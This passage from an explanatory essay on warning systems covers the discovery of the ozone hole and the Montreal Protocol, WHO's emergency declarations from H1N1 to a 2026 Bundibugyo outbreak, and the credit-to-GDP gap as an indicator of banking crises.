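In 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley had fallen sharply each spring. Solomon (1999) recalls in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that scientists had expected losses of a few per cent to become observable in the twenty-first century. Instead, about half of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every September. The loss occurred mainly between 12 and 25 km, where existing theory predicted only a small effect.

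The explanation was the chemistry on particles that Molina and Rowland had left out. During the polar winter, air over Antarctica becomes isolated and very cold, and clouds form in the stratosphere at temperatures below about −73°C. In 1986, Solomon and colleagues proposed that the two reservoirs react with each other on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂

This turns chlorine from two harmless compounds into chlorine gas (Cl₂), which splits into active atoms when sunlight returns in spring. It also converts nitrogen into nitric acid (HNO₃), leaving less nitrogen dioxide to bind the chlorine again. Pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules then combine, and sunlight breaks up the product, releasing chlorine to destroy more ozone. Unlike the cycle that Molina and Rowland described, this one does not need free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height.

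Other explanations were plausible at first. Some scientists thought that ozone-poor air was rising from below, while others blamed nitrogen oxides from a period of high solar activity. Measurements of other gases ruled out both by showing that the air over Antarctica was sinking in spring and contained unusually little nitrogen oxide. Scientists also found high levels of chlorine monoxide, which the chlorine theory required.

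Some of the evidence had been available earlier. In 1978, John Noxon published measurements showing a steep fall in nitrogen dioxide towards the poles, which nobody could explain. Solomon thinks scientists might have predicted the ozone hole if they had understood this "cliff". Measurements at Syowa, another Antarctic station, also showed unusually low ozone in October 1982. The World Meteorological Organization notes that researchers recognised the significance of the Syowa measurements only in the year after they were first reported.

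The Academy's range of 2% to 20% therefore covered less of the uncertainty than it seemed to. It reflected uncertainty about the reactions scientists had included in their models, but no adjustment to the rates of those reactions would have produced a hole over Antarctica. Cicerone had pointed out in 1982 that the models had not changed conceptually since before anyone suspected CFCs. The Academy used the same kind of model to estimate that a two-year delay would do almost no harm. That estimate may still have been right, but it could not justify a twenty-year delay.

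The warning was nevertheless correct that CFCs would destroy ozone. By the 1990s, ozone in the upper stratosphere had fallen by about 10% near 40 km, and the losses varied with height and latitude in the same pattern as chlorine monoxide. This evidence does not depend on estimating what would have happened without controls.

### A treaty that left room for new evidence

Governments made repeated assessment part of their response long before the science was settled. The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required federal agencies to report to Congress on ozone research every two years. The National Research Council wrote *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) to help the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepare one of these reports.

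Twenty nations signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, according to the chronology in *Ozone and CFC's*. This was two months before Farman's paper appeared. The convention provided for cooperation on research and monitoring but required no specific cuts in CFCs. Specific cuts came with the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

By then the ozone hole was well known, but Albritton writes that scientists did not give it to negotiators as a reason for the treaty because they had not agreed on its cause. They had not agreed on the worldwide measurements either. Satellite and some ground-based data showed losses at high altitudes, but critics said that the satellite's sensors drifted, that dust from the 1982 eruption of El Chichón distorted the ground readings, and that six or seven years was too short to establish a trend.

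The scientific case at Montreal therefore rested mainly on theory. If CFC emissions grew by 3% a year, the models predicted a loss of about 10% of the world's ozone in less than 75 years. If emissions stopped growing, the average loss would be no more than about 2%, provided that carbon dioxide and methane continued to increase and offset some of the loss. But even with a freeze, the loss would be about 4% at the latitude of Madrid and as much as 7% at the latitude of Oslo. Albritton thinks these figures were perhaps the most persuasive point for the negotiators, since losses of that size were well outside natural variation.

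The negotiators agreed to hold emissions at the 1986 level from 1990, then cut them to 80% of that level in 1994 and 50% in 1999. Albritton notes that because CFCs last so long, a limited early cut could achieve more than a drastic later one.

The negotiators also scheduled a scientific review for 1989 and a meeting in 1990 to reconsider the controls, so they did not have to decide in 1987 whether a 50% cut was enough. A two-thirds majority of the parties could later tighten the cuts for substances already covered, if it accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The new limits would bind every party without further ratification.

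In March 1988, six months after the Montreal agreement, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had re-examined the measurements, reported ozone losses about three times as large as expected. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. WMO, working with UNEP and national research agencies, published assessments in 1981, 1985, 1988, 1991 and 1994, so decision-makers had a regular source of evidence that no single government controlled. The 1985 assessment, the scientific foundation for Montreal, summarised the work of about 200 scientists from several countries.

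Recovery has been slow, as Molina and Rowland's calculations of CFC lifetimes implied. The 2022 WMO and UNEP assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

### Whether governments simply listened to scientists

Governments acted to protect the ozone layer in good part because they listened to scientists' warnings, but the response also depended on what people were asked to give up. The usual lesson drawn from this history covers only the warnings and the governments' willingness to listen. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), for example, treats the protocol as precaution applied while the consequences were still uncertain.

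Consumers in the United States cut back on CFCs before the government restricted them. Resources reports that worldwide use and release of CFCs, which had been growing by about 10% a year, fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975 because of bad publicity. The entire drop occurred in the United States.

Most of what Americans gave up was easy to replace. Personal care sprays accounted for over half of worldwide emissions, and the task force observed that deodorants in other packaging had sold well for years. Hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper than CFCs but highly flammable, and pumps produced a coarser spray. Refrigerants were harder to replace. Industry representatives told the task force they knew of no suitable substitute for most uses of the two main CFCs, but home refrigerators caused less than 1% of emissions. Under the cost-loss rule, the cost of precaution was low for sprays and high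 for refrigerators, and the 1978 ban covered the sprays.

World production of the two main CFCs fell by 17% between 1974 and 1978, but the UNEP committee noted that some uses, especially foams, were growing. By 1986, according to Nangle, production was nearly back to its 1974 peak. Albritton says the renewed growth was one of the main reasons interest in regulation revived.

The industry's response was mixed. By 1975, nineteen CFC producers were paying for research into the theory, at a cost of up to $5 million over three years. *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, a brief history, says that Du Pont, the largest producer, refused to admit there was a problem, while other manufacturers later agreed to phase out CFCs ahead of the official schedule. Du Pont did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until the Ozone Trends Panel had reported.

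Other governments had access to the same science and did less. Resources notes that most European countries and Japan were more cautious about acting than the United States after the Academy's 1976 reports, and in 1979 the European Community adopted only a voluntary agreement to limit production. The strength of the evidence does not easily explain the difference. Reason attributes the American ban to an environmentalist campaign, and the fall in spray sales shows that many Americans were already worried.

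Estimates of the harm also gave the US government a strong reason to support a treaty. The EPA calculated that, without controls, Americans would develop about 154 million additional cases of the less dangerous skin cancers by 2075. Halving CFC production and freezing halons, a related group of chemicals, would reduce this to about 3.7 million. The agency published both figures to the nearest hundred cases, far more precisely than the science allowed, but the benefit would have been substantial even if the estimates had been off by a large amount.

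The ozone hole's influence on the treaty is harder to judge. In the preface to Rowland and Molina's *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001), Karim Ahmed writes that the hole's discovery made even the most sceptical critics, including scientists in the chemical industry, begin to concede that something unprecedented was happening. Albritton's account shows that the formal scientific case did not use the hole, but the negotiators almost certainly knew about it. The American aerosol ban is therefore the better example of a government acting on theory alone, because in 1978 its supporters had calculations but no measured ozone loss.

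## Yes-or-no alarms with legal criteria: disease outbreaks

The experts who warned about CFCs could revise their estimates for a decade because the damage was slow. An epidemic can grow tenfold in a few weeks, so governments have agreed in advance who must report an outbreak, to whom and how quickly. Their agreement, the International Health Regulations (2005), binds nearly every country. Until 2025 it gave WHO's Director-General only one global alarm to declare, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), with no intermediate levels.

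### From a local cluster to a global emergency

The procedure starts with national officials, who assess an event using a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces the chart, which asks four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
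- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. If not, officials wait and reassess when they know more. Even a single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza is always notifiable, regardless of the questions. For a second group of diseases, such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through the questions. They must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, and the 2024 amendments specifically mention clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause.

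The test doesn't require much knowledge of the disease. On 31 December 2019, health authorities in Wuhan, China, announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them severe. Those facts are enough to answer yes to both of the first two questions, whether or not the disease can spread between people.

Requiring only two yes answers out of four makes the test sensitive. Suppose officials answer yes to each question 80% of the time for a real emergency and 20% of the time for a minor event, and the answers are independent. They will notify WHO of 97% of the real emergencies and 18% of the minor events. If the rule required four yes answers, they would report almost no minor events but only 41% of the emergencies. The lower threshold makes sense because a false alarm does little harm at this stage. WHO generally may not pass a notification on to all other states until it has declared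 an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that control measures are likely to fail.

A government may still prefer not to report an outbreak, since the news can reduce trade and tourism. WHO may therefore act on reports from other sources. It must first ask the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to reply. If the government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other governments what it knows.

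The legal standard for a PHEIC is an "extraordinary event" that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response. The words "risk" and "potentially" mean that neither the spread nor the need for a joint response has to be certain. But the regulations don't define "extraordinary" or say how large the risk must be.

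The Director-General first consults the affected state. If they haven't agreed within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, the question goes to an Emergency Committee, whose members the Director-General picks from a roster of experts. The affected state may put its case to the committee but can't delay the meeting. If the state and the Director-General agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General only has to ask the committee what to recommend. In both cases, the Director-General makes the final decision after hearing the committee's advice.

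A declaration lets WHO issue non-binding temporary recommendations, but it is mainly a call for attention. In *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, committee member Jee (2020) writes that one purpose of the declaration was to alarm countries with weak public health systems so that they would prepare promptly.

### How consistently people apply the criteria

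In 2009, Haustein and colleagues asked the officials responsible for notification in 193 countries to apply Annex 2 to ten fictitious events. An expert panel judged the same events independently. About three-quarters of the officials replied. For the five events that the panel thought notifiable, a median of 82% of officials agreed. For the other five, a median of 51% agreed that no notification was needed.

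The results, published in 2011, suggest that officials report most serious events, along with many that experts would leave out. Over-reporting is the better error at this stage because a first report takes little effort. The 18% who would have stayed silent are more worrying, because a real outbreak often begins in one country, where one office decides whether to report it. Officials may also be less forthcoming in a real outbreak, since reporting in the exercise had no political consequences. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* that more prescriptive criteria and better training could improve reporting.

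The committees at the top of the process are not uniform either. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 66 committee statements about nine events and recorded which of the three parts of the PHEIC definition each one relied on. It found that committees applied the criteria vaguely and inconsistently, and often did not explain which ones an event had met. Published statements may leave out some of the reasoning, but other governments have little else to rely on.

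Two decisions illustrate the inconsistency. In February 2016, WHO declared an emergency over clusters of babies born in Brazil with unusually small heads. Scientists strongly suspected that the Zika virus was the cause but had not proved it. In June 2019, the committee advised for the third time against declaring an emergency over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), even though it had passed 2,000 cases and crossed into Uganda. The committee's acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was little to gain and potentially a lot to lose from a declaration, since other countries might respond by restricting travel and trade.

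Weighing the gains from an alarm against the losses is reasonable, as in the cost-loss rule. But the legal definition covers only the event, not the effects of announcing it. If a committee weighs those effects without saying so, outsiders cannot tell whether it thinks the danger is small or the alarm would be unhelpful.

The time from a committee's first meeting to a declaration has varied from none to nine months.

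| Emergency | Committee first met | PHEIC declared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 0 |
| Polio | 28 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | 7 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 2 |
| Zika and birth defects | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 | 0 |
| Ebola, eastern DRC | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 273 |
| COVID-19 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 8 |
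| Mpox | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 30 |
| Mpox, new strain | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 0 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | −2 |

A warning can come late even when the gap is short. The committee on West Africa took only two days, but WHO had known of the outbreak since March 2014, and more than 900 people had died before the Director-General convened the committee.

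### January 2020

Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the new coronavirus was spreading between people. The 15-member Emergency Committee met two days later, split almost evenly, and advised that the outbreak was not yet a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). According to Villarreal (2022), those attending asked the Chinese authorities for more data.

The committee met again on 23 January, the day China closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. China had confirmed 557 cases, about a quarter of them severe, and several other countries had found cases in travellers. By a preliminary estimate, each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others. The committee also heard of chains of four successive infections in Wuhan and of clusters outside the surrounding province. Several members still thought it too early to declare a PHEIC, given its "restrictive and binary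 nature", and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one.

The confirmed cases were a poor guide to the size of the outbreak. On about the same day as the first meeting, Imai and colleagues at Imperial College London published an estimate based on cases detected in travellers. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million. If an infection took ten days to be detected, the chance that an infected person would fly abroad in that time was about 33,000 in 19 million, or 1 in 575. Other countries had found seven cases, which implied about 4,000 cases in the Wuhan area, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700.

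By 30 January, China had confirmed 7,711 cases and 170 deaths. Another 18 countries had 83 cases in total, and the virus had passed from person to person in three of them. The committee now agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared a PHEIC. The Chinese count had grown nearly fourteenfold in a week, much faster than the estimated rate of infection could easily explain. Much of the increase probably came from tests detecting infections that already existed when the committee first met.

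In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf chaired at WHO's request, concluded that the COVID-19 outbreak had probably met the legal criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020. That seems right, because the definition requires a risk of international spread, and infected travellers had reached several countries by then. The panel recommended that future declarations follow the precautionary principle where warranted, as with respiratory infections.

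However, the panel did not think an earlier declaration would have been enough. Most governments responded to the alarm of 30 January by waiting to see what happened, and the panel called February a lost month. Many acted only after 11 March, when WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word that then had no legal force under the regulations. By this account, the governments' hesitation caused a much longer delay than the committee's, nearly six weeks compared with eight days.

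### Britain's graded risk levels

Public Health England, then the national health protection agency, rated the risk to the UK population on a scale instead of giving a yes or no. The New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group (NERVTAG) reviewed the ratings. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government during a crisis, first discussed the virus on 22 January.

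| Date in 2020 | WHO's yes-or-no alarm | UK risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | No committee meeting yet | Very low |
| 22 January | Committee divided, no declaration | Raised to low |
| 30 January | PHEIC declared | Raised to moderate |
| 21 February | PHEIC in force | Kept at moderate |
| 12 March | PHEIC in force | Raised to high |

The scale let British experts register growing concern on 22 January, when the Geneva committee could only say no, but it did not make them faster afterwards. On 10 February, SAGE's modelling subgroup thought it a realistic possibility that the virus was already spreading steadily in the UK or would be within weeks. On 21 February, NERVTAG still supported keeping the level at moderate. One member, the epidemiologist John Edmunds, wrote after the meeting that it should be high, because the virus was spreading in South Korea, Japan and Singapore as well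 as in China.

It was also unclear what the levels measured. The UK's four chief medical officers raised the level to moderate to signal that the government should plan for all eventualities, and they explained that the risk to individuals had not changed. A reader could reasonably have taken "moderate" as an estimate of personal danger.

WHO also had a graded risk assessment. On 23 January, when WHO had not yet declared a PHEIC, Tedros announced that the risk was very high in China and high regionally and globally. For three days, WHO's situation reports mistakenly gave the global risk as moderate. So governments had an intermediate signal that week, but it imposed no duties and got far less attention than the decision not to declare a PHEIC.

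### Influenza phases that left out severity

In 2009, a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. The first Emergency Committee under the regulations met by teleconference on 25 April, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. WHO declared a PHEIC that day. It also used a separate, more elaborate six-phase scale for influenza pandemics, moving to phase 4 on 27 April, phase 5 on 29 April and phase 6, a full pandemic, on 11 June.

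The phases tracked where the virus was spreading. Phase 5 meant sustained outbreaks in the general population of at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 meant the same was happening in another region too. A virus could therefore reach phase 6 whether it killed one patient in ten or one in ten thousand. Most people who caught H1N1 recovered without treatment.

Moving to the top phase was nevertheless expensive for some governments, because their vaccine contracts took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Several ended up with large surpluses. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, perhaps under the influence of vaccine manufacturers. They noted that in May 2009 WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

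An independent review committee found no evidence of commercial influence, but criticised the complexity of the phases and the lack of a consistent measure of severity (WHO, 2011). WHO introduced a simpler scale in 2013 and advised countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments.

H1N1 did spread around the world, so the alarm was correct about spread. Researchers later estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. But many people took phase 6 to mean that the disease was severe, and the pandemic was milder than they expected. A scale with more levels would not have corrected this misunderstanding, because every level measured spread rather than severity.

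### Mpox and a committee without consensus

Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, began spreading widely outside Africa in May 2022. In June, when WHO knew of about 3,000 cases in 47 countries, the Emergency Committee advised against a declaration, although a few members disagreed. When it met again on 21 July, there were about 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, but only five deaths. Six members favoured a declaration and nine opposed it, but Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later.

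Opponents pointed out that few patients were dying and that nearly all cases were among men who had sex with men, with little sign of spread to the wider population. Some also feared that an alarm would increase stigma. Supporters replied that the outbreak met the legal definition and that it was better to act before the virus became established. Tedros cited the virus's rapid spread by new routes that scientists did not understand well enough.

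The committee has no veto under the regulations, so its disagreement did not prevent a warning. This makes the Director-General personally responsible for deciding how much proof is enough. Tedros could also have declared an emergency on 23 January 2020, when the committee was divided, but he followed its advice and did not.

It is hard to tell whether the mpox declaration reduced the harm. Cases peaked in the following weeks and then fell, and WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. But vaccination, growing immunity and changes in sexual behaviour all contributed to the fall, and some of those changes had begun before the declaration.

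### An extra level below the alarm, or above it

On 23 January 2020 the divided COVID-19 committee asked WHO to consider "an intermediate level of alert". Such an alert would appeal to a committee that thinks a danger is serious but does not want to set off the full alarm. It could have a lower standard of proof, like any warning that leads first to modest measures. Governments could respond by checking their stocks of protective equipment, testing travellers and sharing data, without the harm that a declaration tends to bring.

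Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues oppose such schemes in *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)*. A new level adds another threshold for experts and governments to argue about. It may also delay action, because a committee under political pressure can settle for amber and governments can wait for red. Mullen and colleagues found that committees apply the existing criteria inconsistently, and adding more criteria doesn't fix that.

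Early 2020 mostly supports the opponents. WHO was already rating the global risk as high and the UK had a scale with several levels, but neither led to much early action. However, neither scale required anyone to act at a given level, so this experience is weak evidence about a formal intermediate alert that triggered specific preparations. Such an alert would probably be useful only if governments agreed on those preparations in advance.

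An alarm can also be regional. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, which focuses on Africa, contrasts WHO's alarm with one that the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention can raise for the continent. The African agency declared mpox a continental emergency on 13 August 2024, a day before WHO declared its second PHEIC for the disease.

When governments renegotiated the regulations after COVID-19, they rejected a lower level, an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC, and instead added a level above the PHEIC. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call the amendments the most significant reform since the regulations were adopted after the SARS outbreak. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, but eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, had rejected them. Seven of the eleven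 said they first needed parliamentary approval.

The new level, a "pandemic emergency", is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The disease:

- has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
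- requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

Because a high risk is enough for the first three conditions, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before the events they describe have happened. The definition also improves on the 2009 phases by covering a disease's effects as well as its spread, and it gives legal meaning to "pandemic", the word that got governments' attention in March 2020. But it doesn't help a committee that is unsure whether to raise the first alarm. It may also weaken that alarm, which Health Policy Watch now describes as WHO's second-highest level of alert.

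### Bundibugyo virus in 2026

WHO ended the second mpox emergency on 5 September 2025, two weeks before the amended rules took effect. The polio emergency, declared in 2014, was still in force, although an emergency is meant to be an "extraordinary" event. WHO declared the first new emergency under the amended rules in May 2026.

According to WHO, the DRC declared an outbreak on 15 May after laboratory tests found Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, in eight samples. Tedros declared a PHEIC early on 17 May. At a briefing three days later, he said he was the first Director-General to do so before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). The regulations did not require him to get the committee's view first because both affected governments had agreed.

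WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic* (2026) goes through the legal criteria one by one, as Mullen and colleagues had wanted committees to do. The DRC had only eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and Uganda had found two apparently unlinked infected travellers within 24 hours. WHO inferred that the outbreak was potentially much larger than reported, much as Imai and colleagues had done for Wuhan. It treated uncertainty about the number of infections as one reason to raise an alarm, whereas in January 2020 several committee members had wanted to wait.

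Acting on such fresh evidence led to one error. The statement originally listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, but WHO corrected it the same day after a second test came back negative. The correction did not change the decision, because the two cases in Uganda already showed international spread.

The committee met on 19 May and agreed with Tedros. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) pairs the yes-or-no alarm with risk ratings of very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and neighbouring countries, and low for the rest of the world. Each group of countries has its own recommendations. Those for Uganda and the DRC include tracing contacts and screening departing travellers, while those for distant countries mainly involve preparing for infected arrivals. Together, the ratings and recommendations provide much of what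 supporters of an intermediate level want, although the recommendations are voluntary.

The fast declaration did not stop the epidemic. The virus had been circulating for some time before anyone identified it, no vaccine or treatment had been approved, and fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people in the affected province. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the DRC by 17 November. Of the 720 deaths in the previous three weeks, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, a sign that responders were still finding many patients too late. A week later, Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths.

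Uganda did much better. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) credits the Ugandan government with controlling the virus quickly and records no new cases there between 16 July and the meeting in August. Both countries received the same warning on the same day, but Uganda had only two known cases and no evidence of local spread at the time.

At the August meeting, the committee called the epidemic's growth in the DRC a matter of grave concern but advised that it still was not a pandemic emergency. A pandemic emergency must meet all four conditions, the first of which is that the disease has spread widely across several countries or is at high risk of doing so. An epidemic can therefore kill thousands of people in one country without reaching WHO's highest level of alert.

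## Numerical indicators and graded warnings: financial crises

WHO's committees have to judge each outbreak against a phrase such as "extraordinary event", whereas financial supervisors have decades of quarterly statistics from dozens of countries, including the years before many past crises. Economists have used these records to decide in advance what level of an indicator should count as a signal.

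### How an indicator becomes a signal

The usual method comes from *Leading indicators of currency crises*, in which Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed a warning system for sudden collapses in a currency's value. They tracked several statistics that tend to behave unusually before such a crisis. When one of them passes its threshold, this counts as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. Kaminsky and colleagues set each threshold to balance false signals against missed crises. Kaminsky and Reinhart later applied the method to banking crises.

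Economists compare thresholds by their noise-to-signal ratio. This is the share of calm months in which the indicator signals, divided by the share of pre-crisis months in which it signals. An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless because it signals as often in calm months as before a crisis.

Suppose a country has 240 months of data and two crises. The 24 months before each crisis make 48 pre-crisis months, which leaves 192 calm ones. Three possible thresholds for the same indicator might perform as follows.

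| Threshold | Signals in 48 pre-crisis months | Signals in 192 calm months | Noise-to-signal ratio | Share of signals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 (75%) | 72 (37.5%) | 0.50 | 67% |
| Middle | 24 (50%) | 24 (12.5%) | 0.25 | 50% |
| High | 6 (12.5%) | 3 (1.6%) | 0.125 | 33% |

The high threshold has the best ratio, but it gives a signal in only one pre-crisis month out of eight. Choosing the lowest ratio therefore tends to produce a system that hardly ever warns. To avoid this, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, first required an indicator to signal at least two-thirds of crises, and only then looked for the lowest ratio. The two-thirds minimum is a value judgement about how many missed crises are tolerable.

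The first systems had mixed success. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* extended the method and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses.

### The credit gap

The best-known indicator for banking crises is the credit-to-GDP gap, which the BIS economists Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe introduced in 2002. It shows whether private debt has grown unusually fast compared with the economy. When lending grows fast, banks are often lending to people and firms who will struggle to repay.

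The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how to calculate the gap. The first step is to divide the total debt of households and non-financial companies by annual GDP. This ratio rises over decades in most countries as their financial systems develop, so the second step is to estimate its long-term trend. The gap is the ratio minus the trend, in percentage points.

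The trend comes from a standard statistical tool, the Hodrick-Prescott filter. If *c* is the ratio in each quarter and *μ* is the trend, the filter chooses the trend that minimises

Σ(*c*ₜ − *μ*ₜ)² + *λ* Σ[(*μ*ₜ₊₁ − *μ*ₜ) − (*μ*ₜ − *μ*ₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum is large if the trend is far from the data, and the second is large if the trend bends sharply. A higher *λ* penalizes bending more heavily, so the trend becomes straighter. Economists usually set *λ* to 1,600 for ordinary business cycles in quarterly data. The Basel Committee uses 400,000, which suits credit cycles about four times as long as business cycles. It also runs the filter "one-sided", so the trend for any quarter depends only on data up to that quarter, as it would for an official deciding at the time.

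The gap then determines a suggested level for the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can use to absorb losses afterwards. The buffer is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, meaning its loans and investments after adjustment for how risky each type is. The guide suggests no buffer when the gap is below 2 percentage points and a buffer of 2.5% when it is 10 or more. In between, the buffer rises in a straight line:

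buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8.

A gap of 6 is halfway between 2 and 10, so the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £2.5 billion of capital.

Both the warning and the response are graded, so supervisors only have to decide how much extra protection the current reading justifies, not whether a crisis is coming. However, the suggested buffer has a maximum. Ireland's gap averaged 53 in the year before its 2008 crisis, and the guide would have suggested the same buffer as for a gap of 10.

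According to the Basel Committee's figures, private debt in Britain was 125.4% of GDP in the third quarter of 2004, against a trend of 122.6%. This gap of 2.8 percentage points was the first above the lower threshold, three years before the banking crisis began. The gap reached 10 points in the third quarter of 2006. Authorities give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer, so the full buffer could have come into force as late as the third quarter of 2007, when the crisis began.

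### How well the credit gap has worked

The table below shows the average gap before nine banking crises and what the buffer would have been under the guide, based on the average in the final year before them.

| Crisis | Gap in the third year before | Gap in the last year before | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1991 | 11.0 | 13.2 | 2.5% |
| Sweden, 1991 | 17.5 | 12.2 | 2.5% |
| Japan, 1992 | 11.8 | 2.5 | 0.1% |
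| Spain, 1993 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.4% |
| United Kingdom, 2007 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| United States, 2007 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 2.5% |
| Germany, 2007 | −7.4 | −11.2 | None |
| Switzerland, 2007 | −4.8 | 1.2 | None |
| Ireland, 2008 | 37.6 | 53.2 | 2.5% |

Germany and Switzerland had no lending boom at home, but their banks lost heavily on foreign investments, which a domestic indicator does not cover. The committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 because they fitted past crises, including the ones the guide signalled correctly, so those successes do not prove that it will work on new crises.

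Across 36 crises in a larger set of countries, a gap above 2 preceded 89%, but the gap was also above 2 in 38% of calm quarters. With a threshold of 10, the figures were 67% and 11%, a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.16. No other indicator in the comparison did as well while still signalling two-thirds of crises. Bank profits and losses were nearly useless, and property prices often started to fall well before the crisis, so their signal would have ended too early. Before the 2007 crisis, the extra interest that investors demanded on risky bonds was below its long-term average, so a supervisor who relied on market prices would have seen little sign of danger.

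When an event is rare, it can remain unlikely even after a good indicator signals a warning. If a country has a banking crisis about once in 22 years, about 14% of quarters fall within the three years before one. Based on the figures above, the chance of a crisis in the next three years would then be at most one in two when the gap is over 10, and at most about one in four when it is over 2.

These odds can justify a buffer because it costs little. According to the BIS (2014), recent studies estimate that one extra percentage point of capital lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, so the full buffer might cost up to 0.5% of GDP. If it reduced the damage from a crisis by 5% of GDP, the cost-loss rule would favour it whenever the probability of a crisis was above 10%.

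### Whether the trend can be known in time

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the gap that American officials would have calculated at the time with the gap calculated from all the data up to 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. They arose mainly because each new year of data changes the estimated trend for earlier years. Corrections to the debt and GDP statistics explained little of the difference.

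The revisions led to more false alarms than missed warnings. Edge and Meisenzahl assumed that officials would impose a buffer whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its past values. With each of the usual methods of estimating the trend, the revised gap confirmed at most 40% of these decisions.

They estimated the cost of two apparent false alarms, in late 2001 and mid-2003. If officials had imposed a 2% buffer and banks had kept another 1% for safety, American banks would have been $58.8 billion short of capital in 2001 and $67.3 billion short in 2003. Earlier research had found that each missing dollar of capital reduces lending by $1.50 to $1.86. At that rate, the 2003 shortfall would have cut lending by roughly $100 billion to $125 billion while the economy was still recovering from a recession.

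Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis replied in the BIS's quarterly review, accepting that the trend changes as new data arrive but arguing that the gap is meant to predict crises, not to measure the true excess of credit. They scored each indicator by the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter has a higher reading than a randomly chosen calm one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1. At horizons of more than a year, the gap calculated from past data alone scored better than the gap calculated with hindsight.

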